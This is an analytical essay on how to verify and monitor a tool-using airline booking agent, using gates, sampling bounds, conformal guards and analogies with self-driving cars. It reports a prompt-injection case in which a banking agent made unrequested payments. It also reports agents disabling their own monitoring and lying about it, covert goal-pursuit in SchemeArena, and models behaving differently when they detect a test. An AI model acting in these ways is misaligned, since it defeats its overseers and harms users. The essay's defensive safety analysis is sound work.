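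Three kinds of attack got past AgentCap. Some targeted only the text of the agent's answer, which a gate on tool calls does not check. Some used a tool-call argument that the policy had left unprotected, and others used a field that nobody had labelled as untrusted. In the last two kinds, the gate applied its policy correctly, but the policy was incomplete. Policies can also be too strict by accident. A static check on a customer-service policy showed that no agent could get permission to delete a customer, because the steps required beforehand conflicted with a rule against holding certain permissions together.

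### A harmful series of permitted calls

A gate that checks each payment separately can approve a series of payments that nobody would approve as a whole. In one task from the banking tests with Llama, the user had only asked a question, but one injected instruction led the agent to make four payments of $10,000 to people in the transaction history. Each payment satisfied the rule about recipients.

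A gate can prevent the harm in this example if someone writes a suitable rule, because the harm shows in a finite history. A counter could limit the total that an agent may pay in one conversation, and an airline could limit the number of cancellations in the same way. AgentCap has rules against dangerous combinations of permissions, such as reading sensitive data and sending messages outside the company. Such limits also affect honest users. With a limit of ten cancellations, a travel organiser who has to cancel twelve bookings after a conference is called off would need a human's help.

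A better rule for payments would match each one to a user's request for that particular payment. The NOMOS gate requires that the user requested a change, but it counts any payment to a known recipient as requested. Matching a payment to the right request requires interpreting what the user asked for, and the confirmation property raises the same difficulty.

### Keeping the gate out of the agent's reach

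The proofs all assume that the agent cannot alter or bypass the gate. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao explicitly include this in what they trust. This assumption is not safe for every agent. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases from October 2026 in which agents doing routine software work at OpenAI weakened the systems that monitored them. Both agents considered whether to preserve the monitoring, then interpreted ordinary coding instructions as permission to weaken it. One falsely told its user that it had not done so. OpenAI suggested that the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation yet.

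Those agents could change the software that monitored them. An airline's booking agent does not need to do this. If it has only booking tools, the operator can check in the configuration that none of them can modify the gate's code or rules. The gate should run as a separate program under an account that the agent cannot use.

The operator can also give the booking system's password to the gate but not the agent. If a fault or an agent then disables the gate, the agent loses access to bookings. By contrast, if a monitor that only sends alerts is disabled, the agent keeps working unmonitored.

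## Testing the agent in the context where it will be used

A gate guarantees the basic-economy property, but the confirmation property still depends on a language model reading the customer's reply correctly. Nobody can prove that it always will, but the airline can run the agent on many conversations, count the violations and calculate an upper limit on how often they happen.

### A population to sample from

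A failure rate describes an agent and a population of cases together. If D(x) is the share of conversations of kind x, and f(x) is the probability that the agent breaks the property in such a conversation, the failure rate is

p = Σ D(x) · f(x), summed over all kinds x.

A general agent has no obvious D. One tester may sample legal questions and another programming tasks, and they will measure different rates for the same model even if neither makes a mistake. The natural D for the airline's agent is the population of conversations that customers will have with it under one prompt, one set of tools and one written policy. The airline probably has records of past chats to sample from. Fixing the context lets the airline estimate D, but does not determine it completely, because customers can still ask for anything.

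### How many clean conversations are enough?

Suppose a tester draws n conversations independently from this population and finds no violation. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. The tester therefore needs about 30,000 conversations without a violation to show that the violation rate is below one in 10,000 conversations.

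A single violation changes the 3 in this formula to about 4.7, so 30,000 conversations with one violation show only that the rate is below about 1 in 6,300. If the airline then corrects the prompt, the result is a different agent, and its count starts again from zero.

The conversations also have to be independent draws. The airline part of *τ²-Bench* has 50 tasks, and running each one 600 times produces 30,000 conversations about only 50 situations. Even if those 50 were a random sample of customers' requests and the agent handled all of them perfectly, it could still mishandle as many as 3/50, or 6%, of customers' requests overall.

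Finally, the test counts a violation only if the grader recognises it. If the grader notices only half of them, the observed rate is p/2, and 30,000 apparently clean conversations show only that p is below 1 in 5,000.

### One failure in a billion

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that regulators certify AI systems the way they certify aircraft. An authority would set an acceptable failure probability and a range of inputs, and the developer would show by sampling that the system stays within the limit. In their example, a camera system that brakes for pedestrians, the limit is 10⁻⁹, a figure taken from aviation, and the confidence level is 99%. Levy and Perl note that the developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the number of samples in advance, but they do not give the number.

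The inequality concerns the average of n independent results, each between 0 and 1. For any margin t,

Pr(true rate − measured rate ≥ t) ≤ e^(−2nt²).

Even if the developer measures no failures, t must be 10⁻⁹ and the right-hand side must be 0.01, which gives n = ln 100 / (2t²), or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples. The zero-failure bound needs only ln 100 / 10⁻⁹, or about 4.6 × 10⁹. Hoeffding's inequality needs so many more samples because it allows for as much variation as there would be at a failure rate near one half, even though results hardly vary when failures are extremely rare.

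Neither number is practical for an agent. An airline with a million conversations a year would need 4,600 years of traffic to reach the smaller one. A laboratory that simulated 1,000 conversations every second would need about 73 million years to reach the larger one.

RoMA, the tool behind the proposal, is meant to get more information from each sample by measuring how close the network came to a mistake. It records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer, fits a normal curve to these scores and estimates the probability of failure from the curve's tail. The estimate's accuracy therefore depends on the curve having the right shape in a region with no data. Levy and Perl cite a comparison in which RoMA came within 1% of exact results on the ACAS Xu networks, but an error of 1% is ten million times larger than 10⁻⁹. For language models given text with typing errors, the scores often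 fail the test for a normal distribution. The last step of the procedure also averages over many images and applies Hoeffding's inequality to the average, which again requires the original number of samples.

The limit and the measurement also have different units. The aviation limit is per hour of operation, whereas the test measures mistakes per image. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour, so before comparing the two, someone would have to decide how many wrong images amount to one failure to brake.

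### Succeeding on every attempt

An agent can take different steps from the same starting point. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 262 papers, therefore argues that testers have to describe how much variation is acceptable, since they cannot expect a test to repeat exactly. *τ-bench* introduced a measure of consistency called pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If the agent's success rate on task i is sᵢ, pass^k is the average of sᵢᵏ over all tasks.

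Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different pass^8 scores. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task has a pass^8 of 0.8⁸, or 17%. An agent that always succeeds on four tasks in five and always fails on the fifth has a pass^8 of 80%. The second agent's failures are easier to deal with, because a developer can reproduce them and the airline can send those requests to its staff.

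To estimate pass^k from a limited number of attempts, the tester calculates the fraction of all possible sets of k attempts that contain only successes. Kimi K2 Thinking succeeded in three of four attempts on one of Cao's tasks. Three of the six possible pairs of attempts contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 for that task is 50%. With two successes in four attempts, the estimate would be one in six, or about 17%.

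*NOMOS* tested a small Gemma agent without a gate. It completed 39.2% of airline tasks on single attempts and 23% on all three of three attempts. If all tasks had been equally hard for it, the second figure would have been 0.392³, or 6%. Evidently, most of its failures came from particular tasks that it found hard, and only some came from chance.

Repeating a conversation helps a developer find out what kind of failure has occurred, but it does much less to tighten the limit on p. To tighten that limit with a fixed budget, a tester should run many different conversations once each.

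### The operational design domain

Testing of this kind has gone furthest in driving. A car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its developer has designed it to drive itself, such as the area, road types, weather and time of day. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, explains the usual scale of automation in terms of such conditions. A Level 4 car does all the driving without supervision under certain conditions. A Level 5 car would do so under all conditions, but none exists yet.

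The developer of a Level 4 car therefore makes no claim about any other condition, much as the airline makes no claim about any other prompt. Waymo has most of its robotaxis in cities that get almost no snow, so its crash record contains no evidence about driving in snow, and no such evidence is needed for those cities.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. They were involved in 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have been over the same distance.

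| Area | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo counts its cars' crashes that were reported to the federal regulator and injured anyone, inside or outside the car, regardless of fault. It calculates the rate for human drivers from police records and mileage data in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. Police never hear of about 32% of injury crashes, according to a federal estimate, so Waymo raises the human rate to include them. It also weights that rate by where its own cars drive, because dense districts have more crashes.

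The first adjustment accounts for only a small part of the difference. Without it, the human rate would be about 0.68 × 3.77 = 2.6, and the reduction would still be about 74%. Crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by 82%, and Waymo did not make this adjustment for those crashes.

Waymo's rate varies little between cities, and most of the variation in the last column comes from the human drivers. A company could therefore improve its percentage by moving to a city where people crash more often. Because the mileage data are annual averages, the comparison also does not adjust for the time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night.

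IIHS reached a similar result independently for 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver. Its researchers removed duplicate reports and kept only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer of these than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. Its rate of all police-reportable crashes was only 35% lower than human drivers' in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, although the sample there was small.

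Together these figures are strong evidence about injuries on ordinary streets in these cities. They are much weaker evidence about deaths, which are far rarer. If human drivers were involved in one fatal crash every 100 million miles, then by the 3/n rule Waymo would need to drive 300 million miles without one just to show that its rate is lower. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough to draw a conclusion about deaths.

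The average also combines many versions of the software. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) quotes Bryan Reimer of MIT, who warns that today's cars may differ from the ones that drove many of those miles. Waymo replies that splitting the data by version would leave too few crashes for a reliable comparison, and that it evaluates each new version separately before release.

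### Cars in a construction closure

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in every city that had them. According to Sataua, similar incidents had led to a first pause in May. Waymo made corrections and began restoring the rides in late July, but its cars kept entering construction zones.

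None of this affects the 82%, because the comparison covers only surface streets and Waymo says the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries. An average covers only the events someone chose to count, in the places where they counted them. Similarly, an airline that counted only unconfirmed cancellations would miss an agent wrongly refusing refunds on the day of a strike.

The regulator responded by narrowing the domain. As Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, it added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit and left the service on city streets alone. The evidence about city streets is as good as before. To return to freeways, Waymo has to show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. An average over all freeway miles would be poor evidence of that, because most of those miles contain neither.

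### Replaying real conversations

A developer can test a new language model on real user conversations before releasing it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, from users who allow this, and removes identifying details. It cuts each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message, and the new model writes the next reply. Automatic graders then count instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

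Williams and colleagues tried this on four releases, using about 1.3 million conversations in total. When the rate of a misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation had predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's older method, which uses prompts that have caused trouble before, covers only some kinds of misbehaviour. On those, it was right 54% of the time, compared with 92% for the simulation. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same, mainly because many of them did.

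The population itself changed over time. The rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during the life of one model than between one model and the next, although OpenAI's changes to the system prompt in the same period may explain part of this. The airline should therefore prefer recent conversations.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues then ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release, so the model and the population matched the real service and only the surrounding software differed. The difference in software explained most of the largest errors. Without it, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5.

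Tools make replay harder because their results depend on systems that have changed since the conversation took place. To replay its employees' coding sessions, OpenAI had a second model simulate the tool results. A third model, the judge, saw the real and simulated continuations and had to pick the real one. At first it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. OpenAI then gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only access to network services. The share rose to 49.5%, where 50% would mean the judge could not tell the two apart.

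Testing is easier for the airline because it can restore a copy of its booking database to the date of each conversation and run the real tools on the copy, so it doesn't need a model to simulate their results. To test the confirmation property, it can cut off each conversation right after the customer answers the request for a "yes". The agent's next step shows whether it understood the answer.

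### Changing only the prompt or the tools

The result of such a test applies only to the exact configuration tested. Levy and Perl cite a study by Gabriel Stanovsky and colleagues in which small changes to a prompt's form that preserved its meaning made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time.

Changes in content can have larger effects. Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *SchemeArena*, built 400 scenarios in which an agent has tools and an ordinary task that it can complete honestly. They varied four things separately:

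- whether the instructions also contain a long-term goal, such as self-preservation
- whether they threaten consequences for failing to advance that goal
- how many hints they give about pursuing it
- whether somebody monitors the agent's actions, its actions and reasoning, or neither

The long-term goal had the largest effect on whether the five agents tested worked covertly towards something other than their task. Monitoring had mixed effects, and in several models covert behaviour became more common when only the actions were monitored. Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one model had misbehaved in it, so their rates can't be used to estimate how often this happens in ordinary use, but the comparisons between conditions are still informative. An airline that adds "keep refunds as low as possible" to its prompt has given the agent a goal that can conflict with a customer's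 request, so it should repeat its tests.

There is less evidence on the effect of removing tools. The closest to a controlled comparison is AgentDojo's tool filter, which hardly changed task completion in one test but lowered it sharply in the banking test. The airline would therefore have to use its own conversations to measure the effect of removing a tool.

### When the agent recognises a test

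A test can also give misleading results if the agent detects that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of conversations and asked it which were tests. It identified between 98.9% and 100% of those from traditional test sets, and wrongly flagged 5.38% of real conversations as tests. The tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

A model that can tell a test from real use when asked may not think about the difference otherwise. Mentions of being evaluated appeared in GPT-5.2's written reasoning in 1.2% of runs in one group of alignment tests and 26.8% in another, compared with 0.018% in real use. In the replayed conversations, every measure of test awareness was within a factor of 2.6 of its rate in real use.

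An agent's behaviour can change when it recognises that it is being tested. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites an experiment in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly that they were in a test, and more when the experimenters removed that reasoning. Suppose an agent recognises the test in a fraction *a* of test runs and behaves perfectly in those runs. The measured failure rate is then 1 − *a* times the real one. If *a* = 26.8%, the test understates the real rate by about a quarter, which is tolerable. If *a* = 99%, only 300 of 30,000 conversations without a failure would count as evidence, and the upper limit on the real failure rate would be 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000.

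The tester does not know a, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the Beam model mentions being tested in safety evaluations and in ordinary use. The two rates were consistent except in one set of jailbreak tests. The report adds that a model's failure to mention a test is no evidence that it is unaware of being tested. Similar rates therefore do little to show that a test is sound, though a difference is a reason to distrust it.

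*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes two reasons a model may suspect it is being tested. The task may be one it rarely meets in normal work, such as a high-stakes dilemma, or the environment may look artificial. Changing a flight is an ordinary task, so the airline's main concern is the environment. It should remove clues such as a booking system in which every conversation takes place at the same minute, as in *τ²-Bench*. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) lists several remedies that other researchers have tried, including running the test inside the real deployment's software and adding the test request to the end of a recorded session. An operator with one fixed deployment already has both the software and the recordings.

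### Rare requests and attackers

Random sampling finds common failures but misses rare ones. If a disastrous failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a test of one million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling suspicious cases more heavily, then correcting the results for the oversampling. Levy and Perl's proposal contains a suitable formula, which weights the failure rate under each condition by how often that condition occurs.

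Suppose 2% of customers answer the request for confirmation ambiguously, and the agent misreads 3% of these answers and 0.01% of the clear ones. The overall error rate is 0.02 × 3% + 0.98 × 0.01%, or about 0.07%, and about six in seven of the errors come from ambiguous answers. A tester who knows this can collect thousands of ambiguous answers, whereas a random sample of 30,000 answers would contain only about 600. Collecting extra cases in this way works only for kinds of case that someone has thought of.

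A more serious objection is that attackers choose their messages. A sentence that ordinary customers send once in 10 million conversations may appear in every conversation that an attacker starts, and in thousands more once somebody posts it online. Because the rate p is an average over D, it does not limit the damage attackers can do. Levy and Perl exclude attackers from their certificate. They also concede that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and so certify an unsafe system.

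One reply is to use sampling only for what enforced limits leave open. A gate's proof holds for every message and doesn't depend on D, so an attacker gains nothing by choosing an unusual message. The airline then needs the statistical limit only for the model's judgement of consent. If the gate also restricts each conversation to the signed-in customer's own bookings, a customer who tricks the model into seeing consent can cancel only a trip that they could have cancelled with a plain "yes". A thief with a stolen account could do harm, but wouldn't need to trick the model, because a plain "yes" would be enough. A customer who plans to dispute the cancellation later might word a reply ambiguously on purpose. Apart from such cases, the remaining risk is honest misunderstandings, which a sample of ordinary conversations can measure well.

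This reply works only for harm done through a tool call. An agent that gives medical advice can do harm with a sentence, and no gate on its tools will stop that. An average over ordinary conversations doesn't show how such an agent behaves when someone attacks it, and a tester can only search for harmful answers and report how hard they were to find.

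## Noticing when the agent has left the verified context

Every result so far, from the proof about the gate to the count of clean conversations, holds only in the context for which someone established it. The context can fail in three ways, and each needs its own response:

- **A fixed input changes.** The vendor replaces the model, or the airline edits the prompt or adds a tool. The airline has to verify again whatever relied on the old value.
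- **The mix of open inputs drifts.** Customers still make requests that the agent can handle, but in different proportions. The proofs still hold, but the measured failure rate is out of date, so the airline has to draw a new sample.
- **A single case falls outside the operating domain.** The agent should refuse the request or hand the customer to a person.

### After a fixed input changes

How much the airline has to repeat depends on which evidence used the changed input.

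| Change | What still holds | What needs a new check |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Proofs about the gate and the workflow graph | Failure rates, and any guard that reads the model's internal values |
| Edited prompt | Proofs about the gate and the workflow graph | Failure rates |
| New tool | Proofs about calls to the old tools | Whether the new tool can change bookings by another route; failure rates |
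| New release of the booking system | The logic of the gate's code | The descriptions of the tools and of the cabin lookup; failure rates |
| Revised written policy | Nothing automatically | The properties, the gate's rules, the graph and the test grader |

Failure rates appear in almost every row, and measuring one can take 30,000 conversations, so the airline has good reason to release small prompt edits together.

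The airline also has to know which evidence belongs to which configuration. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) ties driving data to a narrow "operational slice", such as version 5.2 of the software driving at 10 to 15 metres per second at junctions with signals on dry city streets by day. The airline can do the same by storing a fingerprint of the prompt, tool schemas, gate rules and version numbers with each test result. When the software starts, it compares its current fingerprint with the stored one and does not run if they differ. This check does not detect a vendor changing the model's weights without changing its name, so the airline should also run a fixed set of test conversations every day and look for changes.

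### A threshold for unfamiliar requests

To catch individual requests outside the domain, the airline can place a guard in front of the agent. The guard gives each request x a score S(x), which should be higher for less familiar requests, and refuses any request that scores above a threshold τ. Split conformal calibration is a standard way to choose τ.

The airline collects n requests that belong to the domain and that it did not use to build the score. It decides what share ε of familiar requests it can afford to refuse, sorts the n scores and sets τ to the k-th smallest, where

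k = (1 − ε)(n + 1), rounded up.

Suppose that a new familiar request comes from the same pool as the n calibration requests. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined order. The guard refuses the request only if its score takes one of the top n + 1 − k places, so

Pr(refusal) ≤ (n + 1 − k) / (n + 1) ≤ ε.

With 999 calibration requests and ε = 5%, k is 950, and the guard refuses a familiar request only if its score is among the 50 highest of the 1,000 scores (the 999 calibration scores plus its own). With fewer than 19 calibration requests at the same ε, k is larger than n, so no calibration score can serve as the threshold and the guard has to accept every request.

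The bound applies to each request, not to the whole conversation. If the guard wrongly refuses 5% of messages independently, it interrupts 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of ordinary ten-message conversations. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) avoids this problem by calibrating on the highest score in each complete robot run. If an airline calibrates on the highest score in each conversation, the bound of ε applies to the whole conversation.

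### Unfamiliar requests that get through

The derivation doesn't depend on the quality of the score. A guard that gave every request a random score would still satisfy the bound, but it would refuse only 5% of unfamiliar requests, the same share as familiar ones, and let the other 95% reach the agent. The share of unfamiliar requests that a real guard lets through has to be measured, and it depends on how close those requests are to the familiar ones.

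In *SCOPE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a guard of this kind for language-model services. It uses a simple classifier to turn the model's internal values at one layer into a score. When the supported domain was travel, the guard refused 94% of banking questions. The researchers then split 77 kinds of banking request into 38 supported and 39 unsupported ones, and the guard refused only 4% of the unsupported requests, no better than the random score. A score based on distance from the familiar examples refused 18%, but it also refused nearly all of 500 reworded versions of supported requests. The distance score evidently responds more to unusual wording than to unsupported meaning. In a separate test on the same banking data, the reported refusal rate was 94%, perhaps because the classifier had trained on more similar examples of unsupported requests.

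Most requests that fall outside a booking agent's verified context are hard to recognise. A request for a poem is easy to spot, but a request to change a flight for a reason the written policy does not mention looks much like any other flight change.

The bound on familiar requests can fail too, because it depends on new familiar requests resembling the calibration set. A change of season or a new group of customers can make new requests differ from that set even when they are all still within the domain.

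### Detecting drift

Drift can raise the failure rate of an agent that has not changed. In the earlier example, the agent misread 3% of ambiguous replies and 0.01% of clear ones. If the share of ambiguous replies rises from 2% to 10%, the overall error rate rises from about 0.07% to 0.31%. If the airline has measured the error rate for each kind of reply, it can recalculate the overall rate using the new shares. It needs new test conversations for any kind it has not measured.

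A guard's refusals can reveal some drift. *SCOPE* keeps a running number E, which starts at 1. To detect a rise in the refusal rate from a baseline of 5% to 30%, it multiplies E by 0.30/0.05 = 6 after each refusal and by 0.70/0.95 ≈ 0.74 after each acceptance. If the true refusal rate is at most 5%, the expected multiplier is at most 0.05 × 6 + 0.95 × 0.74 ≈ 1, so E does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that E ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%. The airline can therefore check E after every request without accumulating false alarms.

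If the refusal rate jumps to 30% at the start, E reaches 100 after about 14 requests. If it rises only to 10%, E tends to shrink and the airline will probably never notice the rise. Choosing 10% as the alternative would detect that smaller rise, but only after about 220 requests. E also becomes very small during a long quiet period and then takes hundreds of requests to recover, so a live service should restart the test regularly. Daily restarts would cause up to about four false alarms a year. The test can't detect a rise in ambiguous replies if the guard classifies them as familiar, so the airline still needs fresh samples on a schedule.

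### A compiled agent that can fall back on the original

A guard can also decide when a specialised program should return control to the general agent. Jaber and Jaber (2026), in *AUTO*, describe a system that does this. Both work at RightNow AI, the company behind the software, and they designed the benchmark themselves. AUTO works in six stages:

1. **Recording:** it logs every model call, tool call and branch decision of a running agent, with inputs and outputs.
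2. **Counting repeatable steps:** it looks for steps that gave identical output every time the same input occurred, with at least two recordings of each input.
3. **Compilation:** it searches for a short program that reproduces the recorded outputs. If it finds none, it asks a language model for candidates or trains a small model, such as a decision tree. A candidate has to pass a replay of the recorded inputs at a threshold fixed beforehand.
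4. **Guard:** it compares the wording of each new input with the recorded ones and sets the threshold by split conformal calibration.
5. **Fallback:** if the guard refuses an input, a general model or the original agent answers it, and AUTO records the answer.
6. **Recompilation:** after eight new distinct inputs, it compiles again and installs the new program if it passes the replay.

Of 560 recorded steps, 87.1% were repeatable. All the steps that sorted support tickets, extracted fields or routed requests were repeatable, compared with 17.5% of those that wrote summaries. Two matching outputs are weak evidence about any one input, because a step that gives its usual answer 90% of the time will produce matching outputs in about 82% of pairs. The evidence for ticket sorting is stronger because all 40 pairs matched.

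Some repeatable steps did not compile. AUTO did not compile the field extraction because its methods could not build the structured output. It also rejected a language model's candidate that returned the same answer for every input. The replay tests only recorded inputs, so it does not prove correctness on other inputs.

### Three settings on one stream

Jaber and Jaber then ran AUTO on 300 support tickets, with new categories appearing at three points in the stream. They compared the compiled program's answers with the labels they had used to design it. The setting α is the share of familiar inputs the guard may refuse, so a higher α makes the guard stricter.

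| Guard | Fallback | Compiled answers | Wrong against design labels | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose, α = 0.1 | General model | 272 | 133 (48.9%) | $0.0078 |
| Tighter, α = 0.4 | General model | 194 | 55 (28.4%) | $0.0334 |
| Tighter, α = 0.4 | Original agent | 253 | 53.8% | $0.0028 |

With the loose guard, the system answered nine tickets in ten at almost no cost and reported no errors, but it labelled security problems as software bugs 32 times. Tightening the guard more than halved the wrong answers. The tighter guard also sent more tickets to the general model, which used labels outside the permitted list, so AUTO correctly refused three attempts to recompile. The total cost was nearly twice the estimated $0.0177 for running the original agent on every ticket.

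In the third setting, all three recompilations passed and the cost fell to less than a sixth of that estimate. The compiled answers agreed with the original agent on 96.9% of inputs that AUTO had already recorded. But the original agent used only three labels, while the stream had six, so the program reproduced its errors and did worse against the design labels than the loose guard had. Similarly, if an airline compiled a booking agent that often misread refusals, the resulting program would be faster but would misread them too.

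The agreement figure also leaves out nearly half of the compiled answers, since 125 of the 253 were for inputs that AUTO had never recorded. When fraud tickets appeared, they were worded like billing tickets, and the guard admitted most of them. Too few reached the fallback to trigger another recompilation.

The experiment is small, with only 56 distinct texts among the 300 tickets, and real traffic may be much less repetitive. It still shows how a guard can stay within its limit on false refusals while the program behind it gives many wrong answers. In a verified deployment, automatic recompilation also means repeating any proof about the old program before installing the new one, because each new program changes a fixed input.

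### Monitors in vehicles and robots

Some limits of a domain are easy to measure. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) defines ranges of light, fog, rain, snow and speed for a self-parking car, such as 0.25 to 0.77 centimetres an hour for moderate rain. The car compares its sensor readings with these ranges as it drives. The paper also uses decision trees to refine the ranges from simulated runs, but a person needs to review the results. If fog means visibility in metres, as in the paper's definitions, one learned rule puts a fast car in heavy rain inside the domain when visibility is poor and outside it when visibility is better.

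A case can fall within the agent's specified domain and still differ from anything in the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes such cases from those outside the domain. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese road sign is outside the domain, while a European sign missing from the training set is inside it but unfamiliar to the model.

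*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compares three monitors for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One checks the aircraft's position and angles against the limits of the domain. Another checks image statistics, such as brightness, against the training data. The third compares the network's internal values with those from correct detections. The network made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 test images.

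| Monitor | Share of all images rejected | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Domain limits | 20.5% | 23% |
| Image statistics | 19.1% | 20% |
| Internal values | 10.6% | 20% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would have the same figure in both columns, so only the monitor of internal values was much better than chance. Together, the three wrongly rejected 31% of all images, and the error rate among the accepted images was still about 18%. This is a hard test for the monitors of domain limits and image statistics, because they check for unsuitable conditions, not errors. On images with the strongest artificial noise, the network failed 82% of the time and the monitor of image statistics rejected every image, but the monitor of internal values caught only about 6% of the failures.

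Robot monitors have similar trouble when conditions change. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, trained a monitor to recognise when a robot is about to fail because something blocks part of its camera's view. With the blocked view, the monitor scored a moment just before failure higher than an earlier one 97% of the time, but this fell to 69% when the image shifted about instead. Guessing would give 50%. The monitor also gave 3.3 warnings per run under normal conditions, because its threshold allowed 5% of individual steps to exceed it and a run has many steps.

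*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested failure detectors on a real robot arm in unfamiliar scenes. It scored them by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of failures caught. For one robot model, a detector trained and calibrated on familiar runs scored 0.41, while always predicting failure would have scored 0.73. Adding runs with clutter and reworded instructions raised the detector's score only to 0.54. For a second model, the same change raised the score from 0.75 to 0.81, while always predicting failure would have scored 0.77. Calibrating on deliberately varied cases therefore helps, but an airline should compare its detector with one that always predicts failure before relying on it.

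Another option is to look for approaching harm instead of unfamiliar input. *ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) predicts the paths of a simulated car and its neighbours for the next three seconds. If a collision looks likely on enough recent frames, a simpler driving program takes over, and control returns only after a series of safe predictions. This prevented 64% of traffic violations. Harms such as a collision or a forbidden booking change are easier to define than unfamiliar inputs such as an unusual street or customer. The gate already covers forbidden booking changes, so the guard's main task is to find requests for which the rules are unsuitable.

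### Is the fallback itself safe?

A car that leaves its domain should reach a minimal risk condition, such as being stopped at the side of the road. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) points out that if the car doesn't notice it has left, nothing guarantees that it can still stop safely after a fault.

Stopping can also do harm. On December 20, 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic signals across San Francisco. Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many asked for confirmation at once that requests backed up, and the delayed cars added to the congestion. Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford's law school, noted that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others, and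 criticised treating each car as independent. According to Smart Cities Dive, Waymo told its fleet to pull over and later changed the software in every car. The changed software was a new fixed input, so it needed its own check. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should also demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake.

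Interrupting a task halfway creates another risk. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) let a simulated robot begin a forbidden task, then handed control to a model trained not to do it. Several such models finished the task anyway, and some dropped the object the robot was holding. The researchers then trained a model to hold the robot still at every stage of the forbidden task, while continuing to train it on permitted tasks. After taking over, this model completed 1.3% of forbidden tasks and dropped nothing, whereas the original model completed 99.7%. They used the method only for tasks where a test had shown that holding still was safe.

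The booking agent can also leave a request half finished. Suppose it upgrades a basic-economy booking so that the customer can change the flight, but the guard stops the conversation before the flight is changed. The customer has paid for an upgrade and still has the wrong flight. The guard should therefore check the whole request before the agent first changes the database, and any later handover should list what the agent has already done.

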